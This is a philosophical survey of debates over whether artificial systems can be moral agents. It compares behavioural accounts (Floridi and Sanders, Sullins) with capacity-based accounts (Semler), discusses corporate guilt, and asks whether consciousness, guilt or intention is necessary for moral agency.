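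This is a good reply to anyone who thinks goals separate people from machines. It is a less convincing reason for leaving goals out, because companies and hospitals clearly have objectives too.

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call intentions a "nice but unnecessary condition" for moral agency. One reason they give is that behaviour doesn't give us reliable access to another agent's mind. Another is that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would still regard human beings as moral agents even if we described them as zombies with no goals, feelings or intentions.

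But a consequentialist need not accept this, because judging actions by their results does not settle what counts as an action. Someone can think a flood is terrible because it drowns people, yet not think the river acted wrongly. Johnson holds that behaviour is an action only if an intention causes it. Floridi and Sanders offer a different account of action, in which an agent's changes of state are enough, but they do not refute hers.

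"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" argues that artificial agents are already free in the sense that they are not deterministic. It says that an artificial agent could have acted differently if it had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because it is informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The paper holds that this is all we can say with confidence about human freedom as well.

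MENACE shows a problem with this reply. It would have opened in the centre if the operator had drawn a different bead, but drawing a bead is not choosing a move for a reason. Floridi and Sanders also say that a system usually looks undetermined because our level of abstraction hides whatever determines what it does. In those cases, the system seems free only because we don't know what determines its behaviour. They could drop the claim about freedom and keep the rest of their view, since their definition of a moral agent doesn't include freedom.

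In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think the only objection with real force is that a machine can't be responsible for what it does. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine, but use the examples of young children, rescue dogs and Oedipus to argue that a moral agent need not be responsible for its actions.

### Sullins's requirements for robots

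Other defenders of the behavioural view ask for more than Floridi and Sanders do. John Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, sets three requirements:

- No one else directly controls what the robot does.
- Its behaviour is so complex that we can make sense of it only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm.
- We can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

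Sullins gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people. He would call it a moral agent if it worked without supervision and we could make sense of its behaviour only by saying that it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. He does not think it would also have to be a person.

These requirements exclude MENACE and the email filter. We can explain why the filter blocked a message by pointing to the words in it, without supposing that the filter meant well or owed its user anything. Sullins's view is also closer to ordinary thinking about moral agents, because it includes intention and duty. It is still a behavioural view, since the robot need only act in ways we would explain by intention and duty.

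But whether we need to mention a robot's intentions to explain its behaviour depends on what we know about it. A patient's daughter may be unable to understand the robot without talking about its intentions, while the engineer who built it can explain each movement by its program. Sullins requires only that we must attribute intentions and responsibilities to the robot at some reasonable level of abstraction. He therefore has to explain why the daughter's level is reasonable even though the engineer's is more detailed.

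### Whether agency depends on ignorance

Floridi and Sanders have a more serious version of the same problem. On their account, MENACE stops being an agent for anybody who looks inside the boxes and reads the instructions, even though MENACE itself hasn't changed. If the hospital's machine works the same way, it is a moral agent for the doctors but not for the engineer who maintains it. A company could then make its software a moral agent by keeping the code secret.

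In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) accept that agency can vary with the observer. They argue that it emerges from social interactions and is not a property of an individual. They also point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because this can move blame from the company to the model. If agency does depend on the observer, there is more reason to ask who benefits from a particular description.

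A defender of Floridi and Sanders can reply that people are in the same position as MENACE. Suppose a nurse becomes gentler with frightened patients after seeing one of them panic. A complete description of her brain might show this as her neurons changing state according to fixed laws. At that level of description she would not be adaptable either, but no one would conclude that she was no longer an agent. Floridi and Sanders note that philosophers disagree about whether science could describe a human being as an automaton. If it could, then by their test, anyone whom scientists understood well enough would not be an agent.

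The best response is to change the test so that something counts as adaptable if its experience changes how it behaves, however well we understand the mechanism. MENACE plays better after hundreds of games than it did at the start, whether or not anyone has read the instructions, and the same is true of the nurse's gentler manner. Agency would then be a fact about the system, and companies could not create moral agents by hiding their code. But we would have to give up the claim that MENACE is not an agent when we can see how it works, so the test would exclude even less than it did before.

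### Whether the definition admits too much

The behavioural standard for moral agency excludes very little. Floridi and Sanders say that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction, and give the example of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. An immune system is harder to exclude. It reacts to infections, changes even without a new one, and learns from each how to respond to others. It saves lives, and can end one by causing a severe allergic reaction. It seems to meet every condition for being a moral agent, but hardly anybody would say that it does right or wrong.

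This happens because none of the three conditions concerns morality. The email filter learns which words its user dislikes. If it blocks a letter from the hospital, the harm is unrelated to anything the filter can detect or learn about. Under the definition, the filter is an agent because it can learn and a *moral* agent because its mistakes can hurt someone, but what it learns need not have anything to do with the harm.

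H and W are more convincing because they do more than the definition requires. Both track the patient's health and change what they do when a treatment fails. A stricter behavioural view could require moral agents to adapt in this way to the good and harm they do. This would exclude the filter, which has no information about harm, though perhaps not the immune system. It would also bring the behavioural view closer to the capacity view, because an agent that adjusts to how its patients are doing is at least responding to facts that matter morally.

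Floridi and Sanders would probably accept the wider definition instead. They describe the larger number of moral agents as a drawback of their approach, but one they think is worth accepting. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense borrowed from software engineering, in which questions about rights and responsibility do not arise. If the term means only that, there is little reason to object to calling a filter a moral agent, but also less reason to think that doing so tells us anything about morality. Brey avoids the problem by using the term "moral factor" for anything that makes a moral difference within a network of people and things.

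Floridi and Sanders think their term is useful in practice because it lets us identify the source of a harm and deal with it without first finding a person to blame. They suggest that we can monitor and modify a harmful program, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a copy, and they compare these measures with the ways societies treat people who break the rules. Antivirus software already does something similar when it repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

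Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reply that these measures are not penalties, because the program has no aversion to them. They compare the proposal to swatting a fly, and see little value in calling flies moral agents. But they say its practical consequences do not contradict their own view, since humans oversee and steer the machines under both.

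Floridi and Sanders agree that modifying a program does not punish it, any more than building higher banks to prevent a flood punishes a river. The comparison makes it hard to see what calling a program a moral agent adds, because nobody needs to call a river one to build the banks. A program that learns does need closer monitoring than a river, since it may find a way round the barrier, but engineers can monitor it without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

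### The designer's part in what a machine does

Another objection is that the people who make a machine are the real source of the good or harm it does. Johnson says this of the landmine that kills a child years after a war. In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), she and Keith Miller argue that choosing a level of abstraction cannot settle whether a computer is a moral agent, because we could equally choose a level that includes its designers and owners. They think it is dangerous to hide these people when the question is about agency and responsibility, and they want us to describe computer systems in ways that keep them connected to the humans who create and use them.

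Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, make the objection more precise by comparing what a user sees with what a designer sees. They imagine an artificial agent that follows a table of instructions. If it cannot change the table, the designer can see how it differs from a human being, even if the user can't. They conclude that this agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer is still responsible even if the agent can rewrite the whole table.

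Neither conclusion weakens Floridi and Sanders's position much. They already say that an agent must be able to change its rules, so they can accept the conclusion about the fixed table, at least at the designer's level. The conclusion about the rewritable table is about the designer's responsibility, which they don't deny. They think that people who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for them. Someone who trains a dog to attack strangers is responsible for the bites, but the dog still does the biting. Similarly, a machine can be the source of a moral action while its designer is to blame for it.

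They also question whether we can always find a designer. Teams write most software, managers decide what it must do, and many of its parts come from other companies. People keep changing it after its release, and it may interact with other programs in ways nobody could have predicted. They conclude that it is outdated to assume the harm always comes from identifiable people.

Being unable to say which person is at fault does not show that the harm comes from the machine. If a bridge built by hundreds of people collapses and we can't say whose fault it was, we don't conclude that the bridge is a moral agent. The better argument is that a learning machine's behaviour depends on what happens to it after it leaves the designer. No designer decided that a particular filter would start blocking messages from its user's bank. To explain why it did, we have to mention what the filter learned, so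 it does more than carry out the designer's intentions. This makes the filter an important part of the explanation, but it makes what the filter did right or wrong only if we have already accepted the behavioural view.

### Floridi's more recent position

Floridi now puts more emphasis on agency than on moral agency. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a New Form of Agency" appears in Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli's *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, summarises his view that we have separated successful action from intelligence, because AI systems solve problems and affect people's lives without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. The philosopher van Lier, who disagrees with Floridi's account, quotes him describing programs such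 as ChatGPT as "intelligence-free agents".

The behavioural view does not depend on this description of AI. If some machines turned out to understand what they are doing, they would still be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and they could still do good or harm.

In a reply to a critic, published with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Floridi says that we can understand AI systems as "agents with a moral impact" while keeping important distinctions between them and human moral agents. This sounds more cautious than calling them moral agents, and Johnson and Brey could accept much of it. But Floridi cites his 2004 paper with Sanders in support, and under that paper's definition any agent with a moral impact is a moral agent, so he seems to have changed his emphasis more than his view.

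## The case that moral capacities are needed but feelings are not

On the behavioural view, an email filter is a moral agent if its mistakes can hurt someone. Véliz's argument excludes every being that feels nothing, however well it reasons. The capacity view lies between them, because it requires moral capacities but not feelings.

Semler defends this view with a thought experiment in which computer scientists ask philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give the robot any capacity the philosophers ask for except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the project could still succeed. By "moral agent" she means something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. She takes four capacities that a moral agent must have and argues that a robot could have each of them without feeling anything.

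Semler's conclusion would fail if moral agency had a fifth requirement that involved feeling, so she also considers what her list might leave out.

### Intentional action

Moral agents have to act, and Semler, like Johnson, thinks actions must come from beliefs, desires and intentions. She adds that it is hard to see how something without beliefs could have moral obligations.

Beliefs are the easiest case. Semler's example is Kaitlyn, who believes Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it feels like to have it. Intentions are similar if, as the philosopher Michael Bratman thinks, intending involves having a plan. Planning is mostly working out how to get what you want.

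Desires are harder, because wanting something often feels like something. Some philosophers even define desire by the pleasure of getting what one wants or of looking forward to it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure and the desire must be different things. She prefers a popular account in which a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. For example, Thea wants to write on a whiteboard and believes she needs a marker, so she wants a marker but feels no craving for it.

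Thea's example doesn't settle the matter. She wants the marker only as a means to something else, and a critic could say that her reasons must eventually lead to something she would enjoy or care about. Semler traces those reasons back to a desire to share knowledge. Semler thinks this desire has no particular feeling either, but allows that a feeling of fulfilment might come at the end. Thea also feels many other things, while the robot feels nothing at all. The case that the robot has desires therefore depends on defining a desire by what the desire does. Someone who thinks that nothing can want an outcome unless the outcome could feel good or bad to it will reject that definition.

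### Moral concepts

A toddler who snatches a toy acts intentionally but doesn't yet have the concept of wrongness. Semler says that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than attaching the right word to familiar examples. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent should also be able to distinguish morality from convention. Most schoolchildren know that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if there were no rule against it.

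The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp moral wrongness without having felt moral emotions. He compares someone who has never felt them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She could correctly say that a tomato is red, but Rodogno thinks she could not grasp how colours relate to moods, because that depends on what the colours look like.

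Semler thinks this sets the standard too high. The blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and work out that red might suggest anger because people associate it with fire and blood. Semler also mentions Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already has the concept of red.

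Semler accepts that her robot would lack part of the concept of pain, because it would not know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and that pain affects how people behave. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

This seems right for concepts. Many people can talk sensibly about grief before anyone close to them has died. Rodogno could reply that they have at least felt sad about something, but that concerns how well they understand grief, not whether they have the concept.

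### Responsiveness to moral reasons

A moral agent must also be able to act on its moral concepts. Semler divides this capacity into three abilities and illustrates them with Aleks, who is choosing between two ways home. The quicker way would injure a bystander, while the slower way would hurt nobody. Aleks has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quicker way, and be able to choose his route accordingly.

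Someone can have one of these abilities without another. A man might know that hurting people is wrong but be so bad at reading faces that he doesn't notice when he hurts someone. The ability to adjust one's decisions also includes how one would decide in situations that never arise. A woman dividing money between two people responds to reasons if she would have divided it differently had she learned that one of them had stolen from the other.

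Semler agrees that feelings help people act morally. Empathy draws their attention to moral problems, and conscience guides them towards doing the right thing. But she thinks it doesn't matter how the agent gets the relevant information, as long as it does. Aleks could learn about the bystander by feeling alarm at the sight of him or by reading a sign. She adds that fear, frustration and self-interest often make people's decisions worse.

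We may need feelings even though they can mislead us, just as a portrait painter needs eyesight, which can also mislead. Semler's point about information is more convincing, but she assumes that feelings provide only information. Véliz thinks that they also make us care about the information, and that a reason has to be something we care about. Semler replies that a robot acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. She again assumes that a robot that feels nothing can want something.

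Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object, as Véliz does, that no set of rules captures morality. Semler answers that this is a problem with following a rulebook, not with lacking consciousness. An agent without feelings might consider each case on its merits, as people do.

### Moral understanding

Someone could respond to moral reasons by looking everything up in a very good rulebook, without any idea why the rules are right. Semler therefore also requires moral understanding, which she explains using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills considers necessary for understanding why something is true.

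For example, suppose a man promises to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment but goes fishing instead, and the neighbour misses the appointment. This was wrong because the neighbour was relying on him and he had no good reason to let him down. To understand why it was wrong, someone must be able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain why it was wrong in their own words;
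3. conclude that it was wrong, or probably wrong, from the facts that the neighbour was relying on the man and that he had no good reason to let him down;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a similar case, such as that of a woman who agreed to open a friend's shop and stayed in bed;
5. give the right explanation, knowing only that it was wrong to break the promise;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case, knowing only that it was wrong of the woman to stay in bed.

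A child who had memorised an explanation about the fishing trip could repeat it but might have nothing to say about the shop. Semler points out that all six abilities involve reasoning and applying concepts to new cases, and that none requires feeling anything.

They are also all things that an agent can do, which brings Semler's view close to the behavioural view. Chatbots can write good explanations of why it is wrong to break a promise, including in cases they have not seen before. Unlike the behavioural view, Semler's also requires an agent to have beliefs and desires. Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. She was judging the systems of early 2025, and later ones could meet more of her conditions.

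Hills's list may be incomplete. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that people can understand that an action is wrong without being able to explain why, and that feelings can improve their understanding. Semler replies that Sliwa allows for several ways to gain moral understanding, so an agent that lacks one could use another.

### Whether understanding harm requires having felt pain

Véliz claims that understanding harm takes some experience of pain. Semler disagrees, arguing that even people's understanding of harm doesn't depend on such experience. Having been sad does not give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. We know why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, even though we cannot imagine what the octopus feels. Someone betrayed by a friend may come to understand disloyalty better, but he already understood it well enough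 to avoid being disloyal himself. Semler also quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who says it matters that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what it felt like.

Semler acknowledges that everybody in these examples has felt something. Véliz can say that the sad person at least knows what it is to feel bad, and that we worry about the octopus because we assume its pain feels bad too. Semler calls her own claim partly speculative, because nothing yet exists with moral understanding but no consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why a little experience of pain should help someone understand morality in general.

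The second of these is the harder one for Véliz, because many wrongs have little to do with pain. Someone can wrong a friend by secretly reading her diary, even if the friend never finds out. A robot that had never felt pain might still understand that the diary was private and that its owner had not agreed to let anyone read it. If so, Véliz's point about pain would show only that the robot's understanding of morality was incomplete. To exclude the robot from moral agency, she needs her broader claim that beings without feelings can't value anything, including privacy.

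### Motivation and the burden of proof

Someone might understand morality and still have no interest in acting on it. Feelings such as pleasure in helping or guilt about not helping often move people to do the right thing, and it isn't obvious what would take their place in a robot.

Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people do everything for their own pleasure. People sometimes help others simply because it is right, so moral motivation doesn't always aim at a feeling. She thinks a robot could want people to do well, and might even be less selfish than we are, because getting what it wanted for itself would give it no pleasure.

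This answers the claim that people help others in order to feel good, but not the claim that caring about others is itself partly a feeling. A father who runs to catch his falling daughter isn't trying to spare himself distress, but he would be distressed if she fell, and many people would call that part of loving her. Semler's robot could care about people only in the sense of being disposed to help them.

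Another objection is that Semler has weakened the requirements for moral agency so much that a robot can meet them. She replies that her robot acts intentionally, for moral reasons that it understands, and asks why only *conscious* intentional actions should count. If only those counted, people would not be acting as moral agents whenever they did something without being conscious of it. But her opponents could require a moral agent to be capable of consciousness without requiring it to be conscious of every action. Semler can't object to that distinction, because she also distinguishes between having a capacity and using it.

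She also concedes that her argument won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions, as Strawson does. But she claims to have at least shifted the burden of proof, so that her opponents must explain either why an agent without consciousness can't properly have the four capacities or which other capacity it needs. This is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't show that such an agent is possible. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes AI as having some moral competence but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

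### Companies and corporate guilt

Guilt is an obvious candidate for the missing capacity, and companies are a useful test because many philosophers regard them as moral agents without thinking that they feel anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), hold that a group is morally responsible if it meets three conditions:

- It faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, or right or wrong.
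- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge its options.
- It has the control it needs to choose between them.

A water company deciding whether to replace its lead pipes could meet all three. None of the conditions mentions feelings.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, consider whether a company would also need to be capable of guilt, and argue that it could have something close enough. They imagine Acme, a chemical manufacturer that wants to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme's board decides what to do on the basis of the company's goals, which may not be the directors' own. A competitor then accuses Acme of polluting a river, and an internal investigation suggests that the accusation is true. Björnsson and Hess list six features of human guilt and describe how Acme could have a version of each:

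| Feature of guilt | Acme's version |
|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame | The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible |
| Attending to one's fault | Acme looks into what went wrong and hires a consultant |
| Regret, anger at oneself and submissiveness | It reprimands managers and becomes extremely cooperative |
| Holding oneself responsible | It apologises, compensates victims and prepares to clean up the river |
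| Being disposed to change | Greater care about pollution becomes normal at work |
| Responding because one is to blame, not as a strategy | It does these things because it is responsible, even at some cost |

All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought Acme had done nothing wrong. Acme may first have adopted its policy of apologising to protect its reputation, but Björnsson and Hess compare this to human guilt, which may have evolved because it was useful, even though people don't usually apologise to gain that benefit. Björnsson and Hess claim only that if companies can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires, they can have the equivalent of guilt.

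Guilt as people know it is painful, and Acme feels no pain. Björnsson and Hess reply that the pain matters because it is disruptive and the guilty person wants to avoid it. A company trying to change its values also goes through disruptive internal conflict, which it has reason to avoid. This won't satisfy someone who agrees with Carlsson that blameworthy people deserve to feel guilty and that guilt always involves some suffering. Any suffering caused by reorganising Acme will fall on its employees, who may have done nothing wrong.

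Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes a related paradox in which companies can act in blameworthy ways but lack the capacities that would make them suitable targets of angry blame. He resolves it by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

Companies are also of limited help as a precedent for robots, because they contain conscious people. LeBar (2019) points out that, on Björnsson and Hess's own view, the company itself must have the capacities of a moral agent, not just its members. Even if Acme has them, it depends on people who know what illness feels like to tell it why poisoning a river matters. So companies may show that an agent can be responsible without having feelings of its own, but not that there could be moral agents in a world where nobody felt anything. Semler recognises this difference and does not rest her argument on companies.

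### Bernáth's case against responsible machines

In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* (2021), Bernáth argues that nobody has given a good enough reason to hold unconscious machines responsible. He thinks there are two strong reasons not to. One, close to Véliz's, is that a machine could follow the rules of good care without knowing why they mattered, because it had never experienced suffering or joy.

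The other concerns blame, which he thinks is meant to make people feel shame or guilt. He imagines blaming a woman who replies that she sees why you are angry, knows that she should have acted differently, and will do better in future, but feels nothing. He says you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, when you could simply have told her why she was wrong. If she had done something evil, you would still be angry and want her to feel worse.

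Bernáth then criticises what he calls the Extension Argument, which he finds mainly in the work of Jaap Hage and Daniel Dennett:

1. No difference between advanced unconscious machines and adult humans matters to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by considering the consequences.
3. It could turn out that holding machines responsible has good consequences overall.
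4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, that kind of being is responsible.
5. Therefore, it could turn out that unconscious machines are morally responsible.

Hage supports the first premise by saying that science leaves no room for conscious experience to affect what people do. Bernáth replies that the same reasoning would show that conscious experience doesn't exist, since science has not explained how it arises either. Without conscious experience, there would be no suffering or joy, and it would be hard to say what made any consequences good or bad.

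He also thinks the argument treats moral intuitions inconsistently, because it dismisses the common belief that responsibility requires consciousness but relies on more controversial claims about consequences. As for the third premise, philosophers disagree about whether holding even people responsible does more good than harm. The fourth premise confuses being responsible with being useful to blame. When we ask whether someone is responsible for a fire, we want to know what she did before it started, not whether blaming her will prevent another one.

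These are good objections to the Extension Argument, especially to its fourth premise, but Semler doesn't use that argument. She doesn't claim that conscious experience has no effect on behaviour or that responsibility depends on the consequences of blame. Bernáth's two initial reasons are more of a problem for her. She has a reply to the one about understanding. On blame, she accepts that some of our practices would make no sense for an agent without feelings. For example, there would be no point in praising a robot to make it happy, but she thinks it could still deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reason.

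Bernáth's example of the unfeeling woman partly supports Semler. We may not see the point of blaming the woman, but we don't doubt that she did wrong, and she knows it too. Someone could therefore agree with Bernáth that blame is inappropriate and still regard the woman as a moral agent. But Semler defines moral agents as capable of responsibility, so she also has to show that deserving blame doesn't require being able to feel it.

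### Moral agents who are not moral patients

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that existing AI systems have genuine agency, even the basic kind they attribute to bacteria. A bacterium adjusts its behaviour to survive, whereas they say that AI systems pursue goals people have given them and cannot critically revise their own values. They also describe language models as only reacting to prompts. This is less true of newer systems that can work for hours on their own, though their point about goals doesn't depend on how long a system can work.

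Formosa and colleagues do allow that future machines might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. They compare a toaster whose designers gave it a warning light with an imaginary one that turns on its light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people. Even the second toaster can do very little, and to count as a limited moral agent, a machine would have to identify and weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations. They think the most promising approach combines learning from examples with explicit moral principles. They explore this possibility without arguing for it, and they accept that such a machine might only appear to deliberate.

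If a machine of this kind were possible, it might be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues suggest that a moral patient must be able to register consciously that something is good or bad for its interests. On that view, a machine without consciousness could have duties to us even though we had none to it. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent. But smashing the machine would affect it, and the question is whether doing so would wrong the machine or only its owner.

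Semler also mentions this possibility, but her argument makes it harder to defend. She says an agent without feelings could have real desires, and some philosophers think desires are enough to make something a moral patient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites one of them, Ali Ladak, who argues that an AI system with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not it is conscious. If the robot really wants to finish its work, stopping it for no reason might wrong it. Semler could avoid this conclusion by saying that desires without feelings are enough for action, but that desires matter morally only if their satisfaction or frustration can feel like something.

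In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler assumes that conscious humans are moral patients and unconscious machines are not, and argues that this difference affects which decisions we should let machines make. If two human doctors are equally good, we have no reason to prefer either. But she thinks we sometimes have reason to prefer a human to an equally competent machine, even if the machine is a moral agent, because some decisions depend on relationships or on a kind of responsibility that an agent without feelings can't take on.

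## Whether inner moral states are sufficient but not necessary

Someone who thinks Semler's unfeeling robot could be a moral agent need not dismiss intention, conscience and guilt. She could say that having them is one way to be a moral agent, and that there are other ways. Her argument would be:

1. Anyone who acts from intention, has a conscience and is capable of guilt is a moral agent.
2. Some moral agents lack these states.
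3. Therefore, these states are sufficient for moral agency but not necessary.

The conclusion follows, but the claim that inner moral states are sufficient for moral agency doesn't support the claim that some moral agents lack them. Similarly, a customer who knows that a pub accepts passports as proof of age still doesn't know whether it accepts driving licences.

Semler warns against "substituting sufficiency for necessity", which means assuming that because certain human capacities are enough for moral agency, every moral agent must have them. The mistake is easy to make because ordinary adults are the only beings nearly everyone accepts as moral agents, and they tend to have all of these capacities.

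A moral agent that had intentions but could not feel guilt would show that guilt is unnecessary for moral agency, but not that intention is. Three moral agents, one without conscience, one without guilt and one without intention, would show that none of these states is necessary by itself, though a moral agent might still need at least one of them.

### Whether the states are enough

To test whether conscience, guilt and intention are sufficient for moral agency, we need cases in which all three are present but something else is missing. Their sufficiency sounds obvious because we picture an ordinary adult, who has much else besides these states.

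Suppose a stranger controls a man's every decision through a brain implant. The stranger gives him the intention to hit his brother, and the man does. He is horrified, judges that he has behaved badly and feels guilty, but the next day he does it again. He has conscience, guilt and intention, yet the stranger seems to be the one who does wrong.

An example with a smaller loss of control would not support the same point. A woman who can't stop herself stealing from shops can still decide whether to lie to her husband about it. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) treats moral agency as a lasting status that people keep even when someone coerces or physically restrains them. So a moral agent needs control over a reasonable part of what it does, but not all of it.

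A small child raises a different problem. A two-year-old reaches for a biscuit and knocks a cup off the table. She sees her mother's face, bursts into tears and tries to fit the pieces back together. She meant to get the biscuit, and she seems to feel guilty about the cup. But she might have cried just as much if the cat had knocked it over, and not at all if she had bitten her brother. Semler would say that she is not a moral agent, because she has no concept of wrongness. (Philosophers who accept that some moral agents are not responsible for what they do might include her.)

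Adults can also feel guilty about things that aren't moral wrongs. Suppose a retired diplomat lies awake because he once seated a bishop below a baron. He writes to apologise and takes more care over his next dinner. He has also cheated his niece out of her inheritance, but that doesn't trouble him, because he holds himself strictly to the rules of etiquette and to no moral standards.

But a moral agent's standards need not be correct. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. His standards are terrible, but they are about what people owe one another, and he is clearly a moral agent. Gudmunsen suggests that a moral reason is one that plays a role in a plausible moral theory, and that a moral agent must be able to respond to a wide range of such reasons. He admits he can't fully explain what makes a theory plausible. If a community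 settled every moral question by tossing a coin, he would rely on ordinary intuition to say that the result was not a moral reason.

Finally, a moral agent must be able to affect something. A ghost who didn't know he was dead might see a child walking towards a cliff, try to grab her and feel guilty when his hand passed through her arm. He would have done nothing wrong, because he couldn't affect anything.

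Someone could answer most of these cases by defining the states more narrowly. If conscience means judging oneself by *moral* standards, the diplomat has no conscience. If guilt means recognising that one has done wrong, the child feels only distress. These replies are fair, but they defend the claim by including moral understanding in the states. It is clearer to list control, moral content and the power to act as separate requirements.

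With these additions, the claim of sufficiency is very plausible. But a sufficient set of conditions remains sufficient if we add an irrelevant one. Anyone who met all these conditions and also owned a hat would be a moral agent, though the hat would make no difference. Guilt might be irrelevant in the same way. Himma doesn't mention it in the conditions he considers sufficient for moral agency.

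### Whether a moral agent could lack them

The most direct way to show that inner moral states are unnecessary is to give an example of a moral agent that lacks them. Philosophers have suggested dogs, companies and computer programs. But anyone who thinks the states are necessary will deny that these are moral agents.

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* (1998), Haksar describes a Kantian view on which moral agency requires an inner life. On this view, companies and states are not moral agents however well they are organised, because they have no joys or sufferings apart from those of their members. One philosopher offers a company as a counterexample, but a Kantian would deny that it is a moral agent. Kantians would also say that if your family rescued you from a burning house out of love and not duty, the rescue itself was not an exercise of moral agency, although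 your family may have exercised it earlier by cultivating the right feelings.

Gudmunsen objects that arguments that use unfeeling zombies to support the inner-state view beg the question, because people accept the example only because they already accept the conclusion. He compares them to an argument about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. Someone who believes in phlogiston will feel certain that a fireplace without any could never hold a fire, but that certainty comes from the theory and is not evidence for it. The objection is fair against anyone who just finds it obvious that zombies are not moral agents. It is less effective against Véliz, who also argues that a being without feelings can't value anything.

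Psychopaths are better examples than email filters because many people who think moral agents need a conscience already think that a psychopath who kills someone for money has done wrong. But philosophers disagree about which inner moral states psychopaths lack. Psychopaths clearly have intentions, so they can't show that intention is unnecessary. Levy notes that philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires moral concepts. A psychopath may not understand what is distinctively bad about causing distress, but he can understand that the law forbids certain actions, and this might be enough to make him responsible to some degree.

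Another approach is to ask what an inner state does and whether something else could do it instead. Behdadi and Munthe describe a radical proposal by Michael and Susan Anderson that a machine can do right without intentions or free will. In the Andersons' view, it need only act as morality requires and be able to justify its actions by citing an acceptable principle it was following. Behdadi and Munthe themselves argue that practical rationality consists of dispositions, such as weighing goals and acting on the result, and that some machines already have these in narrow areas such as share trading.

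This approach works only against people who value a state for its effects. A man who has lost his father's watch will not be satisfied with one that keeps better time. Similarly, Carlsson would not accept a painless substitute for guilt, even if it led to the same apologies and repairs.

### The argument that we could never check

Some philosophers argue that inner states can't be necessary because we have no way of observing them. Sullins, for example, says we don't have to prove that a robot has intentions in the strongest sense, since we can't prove it of human beings either. Gudmunsen sets out an argument of this kind about consciousness, which would also apply to guilt if guilt has to hurt:

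1. People do not know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they do not know this, they can't take consciousness into account when deciding which agents are moral agents.
3. If they can't take it into account, it can't be a condition of moral agency.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen thinks this version claims too much, because we have good evidence that other humans are conscious. Himma's objection is that being a moral agent is different from being recognisable as one. The philosopher Leonard Dung, writing about moral patients, gives the example of water, which would still be H2O even if we could not test the chemical structure of most things.

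Gudmunsen replies by imagining a planet where half of what looks like water is H2O, the other half is a different compound, and nobody could ever tell them apart. He thinks that when people there say "water", they mean both. Similarly, he argues, if we can't detect consciousness, "moral agent" can't refer only to conscious beings. He limits the argument to non-humans to allow for what we know about other humans. He concludes that non-humans don't need to be conscious to be moral agents, and that keeping a condition we can check only in ourselves would be unjustifiably human-centred.

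But the same reasoning would give an absurd result about pain. It is hard to know whether lobsters feel anything, so it is hard to know whether they are ever in pain. It does not follow that a lobster could be in pain without feeling anything. The people on Gudmunsen's planet have no idea that there are two compounds, whereas we know pain from our own experience and can wonder whether a lobster feels it. We can wonder in the same way whether a machine feels guilt, and nothing prevents us from using "moral agent" only for beings that can feel guilt.

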